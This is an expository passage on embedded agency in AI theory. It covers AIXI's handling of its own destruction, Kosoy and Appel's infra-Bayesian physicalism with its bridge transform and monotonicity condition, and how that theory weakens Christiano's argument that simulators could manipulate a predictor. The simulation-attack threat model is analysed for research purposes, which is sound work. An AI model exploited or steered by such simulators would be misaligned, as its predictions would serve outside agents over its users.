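The predictor's own destruction is the harder case. Bensinger discussed it for AIXI, Hutter's design for an agent that predicts with the Solomonoff prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. He argued that AIXI might drop an anvil on its computer to see what would happen, because it has no hypothesis in which its data ends.

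The claim about the hypotheses is not literally true, because some programs print the data so far and then nothing more. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the prior's missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies at the next step. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero.

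Bensinger replied that a program needs extra bits for an instruction to stop, but a program's output can end without one. Suppose the observer program reads signals from a wire in the robot, and the anvil crushes the wire. Depending on how the program works, it might print blanks, read the wreckage as if it were still a wire, or wait for a signal that never comes. In the last case, the data end without any added instruction. An AIXI researcher who commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument thought the difference hardly mattered, since AIXI can also consider an endless black picture with the worst possible reward.

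AIXI could have evidence about its own destruction before it happens. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined an AIXI running on several machines that share data from different places. Whenever a machine is destroyed, AIXI stops receiving data from that place. After a few losses, a program that treats all the machines alike may well be shorter than one that makes an exception for the last one left.

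A more serious weakness is that AIXI comes to underestimate risks it has survived. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero as it keeps surviving, however dangerous its world is. For example, AIXI might start with equal confidence in two hypotheses, one with no risk and one with a 1% chance of death at every step. Under the second, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If it does survive them, it will favour the safe hypothesis by about 23,000 to 1, even if the risk is real. The estimate can stay high for actions it hasn't tried, so AIXI might still avoid the anvil.

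AIXI also can't represent how its own thinking affects the world. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation that lets it break the box open and take all ten. The prizes are destroyed if a thermometer shows that the agent's computer is too hot. Each of AIXI's hypotheses receives only the agent's actions as input, so it can't distinguish an agent that takes one prize immediately from one that calculates until it overheats and then reaches for one prize, although the second agent gets nothing. A predictor that watches a street has this problem only if its forecasts, or the heat from its computer, affect what the camera records.

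### Beliefs about physics and about programs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) is a detailed attempt to include the predictor in its own hypotheses. The predictor looks for places in the world where its own program is running and uses them to work out what it should expect to observe.

Each hypothesis describes both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states and Γ the set of possible combinations of the programs' outputs. If there is one program and it outputs either L or R, Γ has two members. With ten such programs, it has 1,024. Only one member of Γ is correct, but a predictor can't run every program, so it may not know which. In particular, it doesn't know what its own program will output until it has decided.

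An ordinary Bayesian would assign probabilities to L and R. Kosoy and Appel leave those probabilities unspecified by making each hypothesis a *set* of probability distributions. One distribution in the set makes L certain, another makes R certain, and others lie in between. The agent judges each plan by whichever distribution in the set is worst for that plan.

The central rule is that a world runs a program if the world would look different depending on what the program outputs. Suppose a robot's program G receives a picture of a red room and outputs L or R, which means raising the left or the right arm. The world has three possible states:

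| Physical state | Probability if G outputs L | Probability if G outputs R | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm up | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Right arm up | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Both arms down | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A raised arm reveals what G did with the red picture. Lowered arms reveal nothing, and they are equally likely in both cases. The world therefore runs G on the red picture with a probability of at least

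$$1-\sum_{x\in\Phi}\min\big(\varphi_L(x),\varphi_R(x)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_{x\in\Phi}\big|\varphi_L(x)-\varphi_R(x)\big|=0.6$$

where φ_L and φ_R are the two columns of probabilities. In a world of bare rock, the columns would be identical and the result would be zero.

The *bridge transform* extends this rule to many programs at once. It takes each combination of outputs y and physical state x and adds a set α of the outputs that x leaves open. An alternative y′ can belong to α only if the hypothesis also allows x together with y′. For example, α contains only L when the left arm is up, but can contain both L and R when both arms are down.

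The full definition also applies to probabilities. We can take any distribution over these combinations and replace the outputs however we like, without changing the physical states. After we discard the cases where the new output isn't in α, what remains must still fit within the original hypothesis.

A single probability distribution fails here. Suppose a hypothesis about the world of rock gave L and R exactly 50% each. If α contained both outputs, one could replace every R with L, which would make L certain and contradict the hypothesis. So α can contain only the actual output, and under the rule the rocks would count as running G. In reply to a commenter, Kosoy wrote that with ordinary probabilities more or less every program would count as running everywhere.

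Another toy world has just two states, a positive or a negative voltage on a wire. Under one hypothesis, the voltage is positive when G outputs 1, and under another, it is positive when G outputs 0. Under either hypothesis, the voltage reveals G's output, so the world runs G. But averaging the two hypotheses with equal weights makes the probability of a positive voltage 50% whatever G outputs, so the voltage seems to reveal nothing. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately before averaging.

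### How the predictor finds itself

In the three-state world, the hypothesis gives the robot at least a 60% probability of seeing a red room, because 60% is the smallest probability with which the world runs G on a red picture. In general, the input to G is the whole history of observations and actions, and a world predicts a history if it runs G on that history. A program can obtain its own text through a standard technique called quining, so G can carry out this search for itself.

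A history counts as real only if the world also ran G on every earlier part of it. Without this condition, if somebody started a copy of the robot with false memories of three years at a window, those memories would count as a real history. Kosoy and Appel treat the actions of such a copy as outside the agent's control, because an agent that had to allow for false memories could never learn from its past.

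The number of copies makes no difference in this theory, unlike in UDASSA. Kosoy defends this in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. It is hard to say whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is running two copies of a program, even though two servers in different rooms look like two copies. Under Kosoy's rule, all that matters is whether a world depends on G's output for a given input, so thicker wires add no weight, and a trillion reconstructions of one planet count no more than one. If a world runs G on both a red and a green picture, the theory predicts both and gives no odds between them.

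Without a pointer, a multiverse that runs every program might dominate the other hypotheses, since it has a short description and runs G on every possible history. Kosoy and Appel answer that such a world usually has little influence on decisions, because everything happens in it whatever the agent does, so all plans score about the same. This is a good reason to ignore the multiverse when choosing an action, but it is less useful to someone who only wants a probability for the next frame.

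The theory also resolves Kosoy and Appel's complaint about the towel over the camera. A physicalist hypothesis in which the towel changes the laws of physics would have to describe the blackout either in physical terms or as G receiving black pictures, and they expect that description to take about as many bits as G's own program.

### Why simulations would lose most of their advantage

The simulators in Christiano's argument gain much of their weight because their data take fewer bits to locate and decode than a camera's. Suppose our laws take 500 bits to specify and reading our camera takes 300, while the simulators' laws take 480 and reading their output takes 200.

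| | Our world | Simulators' world | Odds for the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pointer and bridge rule | 800 bits | 680 bits | 2^120 to 1 |
| With laws only | 500 bits | 480 bits | About a million to 1 |

Kosoy's theory uses the same test to locate the predictor under both the true hypothesis and the simulation hypothesis, so neither needs extra bits for a pointer or a bridge rule. The simulation hypothesis is still more probable here because its laws are simpler. Kosoy and Appel accordingly say that such attacks remain possible, but that the simulation is no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the true hypothesis.

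The simulators' task would also be harder. Christiano's agents only have to write a copy of the camera's data in a convenient place, but a physicalist predictor would ignore that copy unless the simulators also ran the predictor's program on it.

Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe would agree on whether they are in a simulation, because neither gives its own viewpoint a special place in its hypotheses. A proof would answer the worry that an AI and its users could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether they are in a simulation.

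The theory makes the question much less important for simulations that never depart from the original. An agent of this kind assigns value only to computations, so it values a physical street and a perfect simulation of one equally. Kosoy accepts this consequence and thinks some people may find it liberating.

### The monotonicity condition

The theory's most controversial part is a restriction on what an agent can want. In the robot example, 60% was only a minimum. A finer description of the world might include the voltages in the robot's computer, which might depend on G's output even when both arms are down. Since a finer description is always possible, the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't.

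The agent judges plans by the worst case, so it gains nothing from wanting a program not to run. The worst case is always that the program runs anyway. Its loss, a number that measures how bad an outcome is, must therefore never rise when more programs run. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green one, this means

$$L(\text{neither})\ \ge\ L(\text{red}),\,L(\text{green})\ \ge\ L(\text{both})$$

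Death is then the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and an additional copy can never make things worse. An agent that cares about others can't regard any world as worse than nothing, though most people can easily imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be.

Kosoy and Appel consider several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, since human evolution did not require it. The mathematics may be wrong, although the simplest repair would spoil the way the theory handles finer descriptions. An agent can also never be certain that death is the end, so it might rank death above the worst outcome because of what could follow. Another response is to accept the condition. They argue that an AI with human values and this restriction would usually still choose well, because the restriction matters mainly when the alternative to destroying everything is even worse, but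 this is little comfort in those cases, where the error would be most terrible.

About a year later, Kosoy still called the condition the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". According to a note since added to the original post, there seem to be interesting ways to avoid it.

### What the theory still lacks

Kosoy's theory requires the predictor to know its own program, but an ideal Solomonoff predictor doesn't have one. It can't adopt the theory as one of its hypotheses, because the hypothesis would have to include an infinitely long description of the predictor. A computable agent could include a description of itself, but Kosoy and Appel cite a result that an agent's intelligence, measured against the Solomonoff prior, can't exceed the description length of its program. Very intelligent agents therefore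 have long programs, and would give little weight at first to a hypothesis that includes them.

Kosoy acknowledges that an agent with access to a separate computer might get round this by running a shorter version of its own program there. The agent could then discover physicalism for itself, and might be less vulnerable to simulators than Christiano's argument suggests. In the interview, Kosoy says she and Appel are still somewhat confused about this.

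The claim that physicalist hypotheses save the bits needed for a bridge rule is also unproven. Every such hypothesis has to describe how physical states depend on the outputs of programs. In the wire example, the hypothesis still has to specify which voltage goes with which output. If the laws of physics settle this, specifying it takes no extra bits, but Kosoy and Appel had not yet defined a counterpart of the Solomonoff prior that could be used to count the bits, and they list this as future work.

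There is no practical algorithm either. The original post covers only finite sets of states and programs and proves no guarantees about learning. Kosoy told Filan it should be provable that if an agent can discover which universe it is in through an experiment that loses it little, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. With a counterpart of the Solomonoff prior, the agent's decisions would be uncomputable. Adding time limits to the prior would make them computable, but they would take an extremely large amount of computation.

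The original theory also assumed an ordinary set of physical states, which doesn't fit quantum mechanics. Kosoy has since sketched a version that gives every measurable quantity a definite value with the usual quantum probabilities, but leaves the correlations between different quantities open. The agent's worst case is a universe that runs as few programs as possible. This version has only one history, so it would avoid Finney's worry about needing a long pointer to one branch among many.

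As of late 2025, there was no agreed definition of when a physical system carries out a computation. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* raises the possibility that a simple definition exists but no computer can apply it. A bridge rule based on that definition would be infinitely long by Solomonoff's standards. One candidate definition is Kosoy's test of whether the world depends on a program's output, which is at least precise for finite sets.

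The same problem arises when several agents learn together. Researchers who more recently extended AIXI to this setting found that each agent has to predict others that are forming beliefs about it. This gives each agent a practical reason to include itself in its model of the environment, even if it never considers whether its camera is real.
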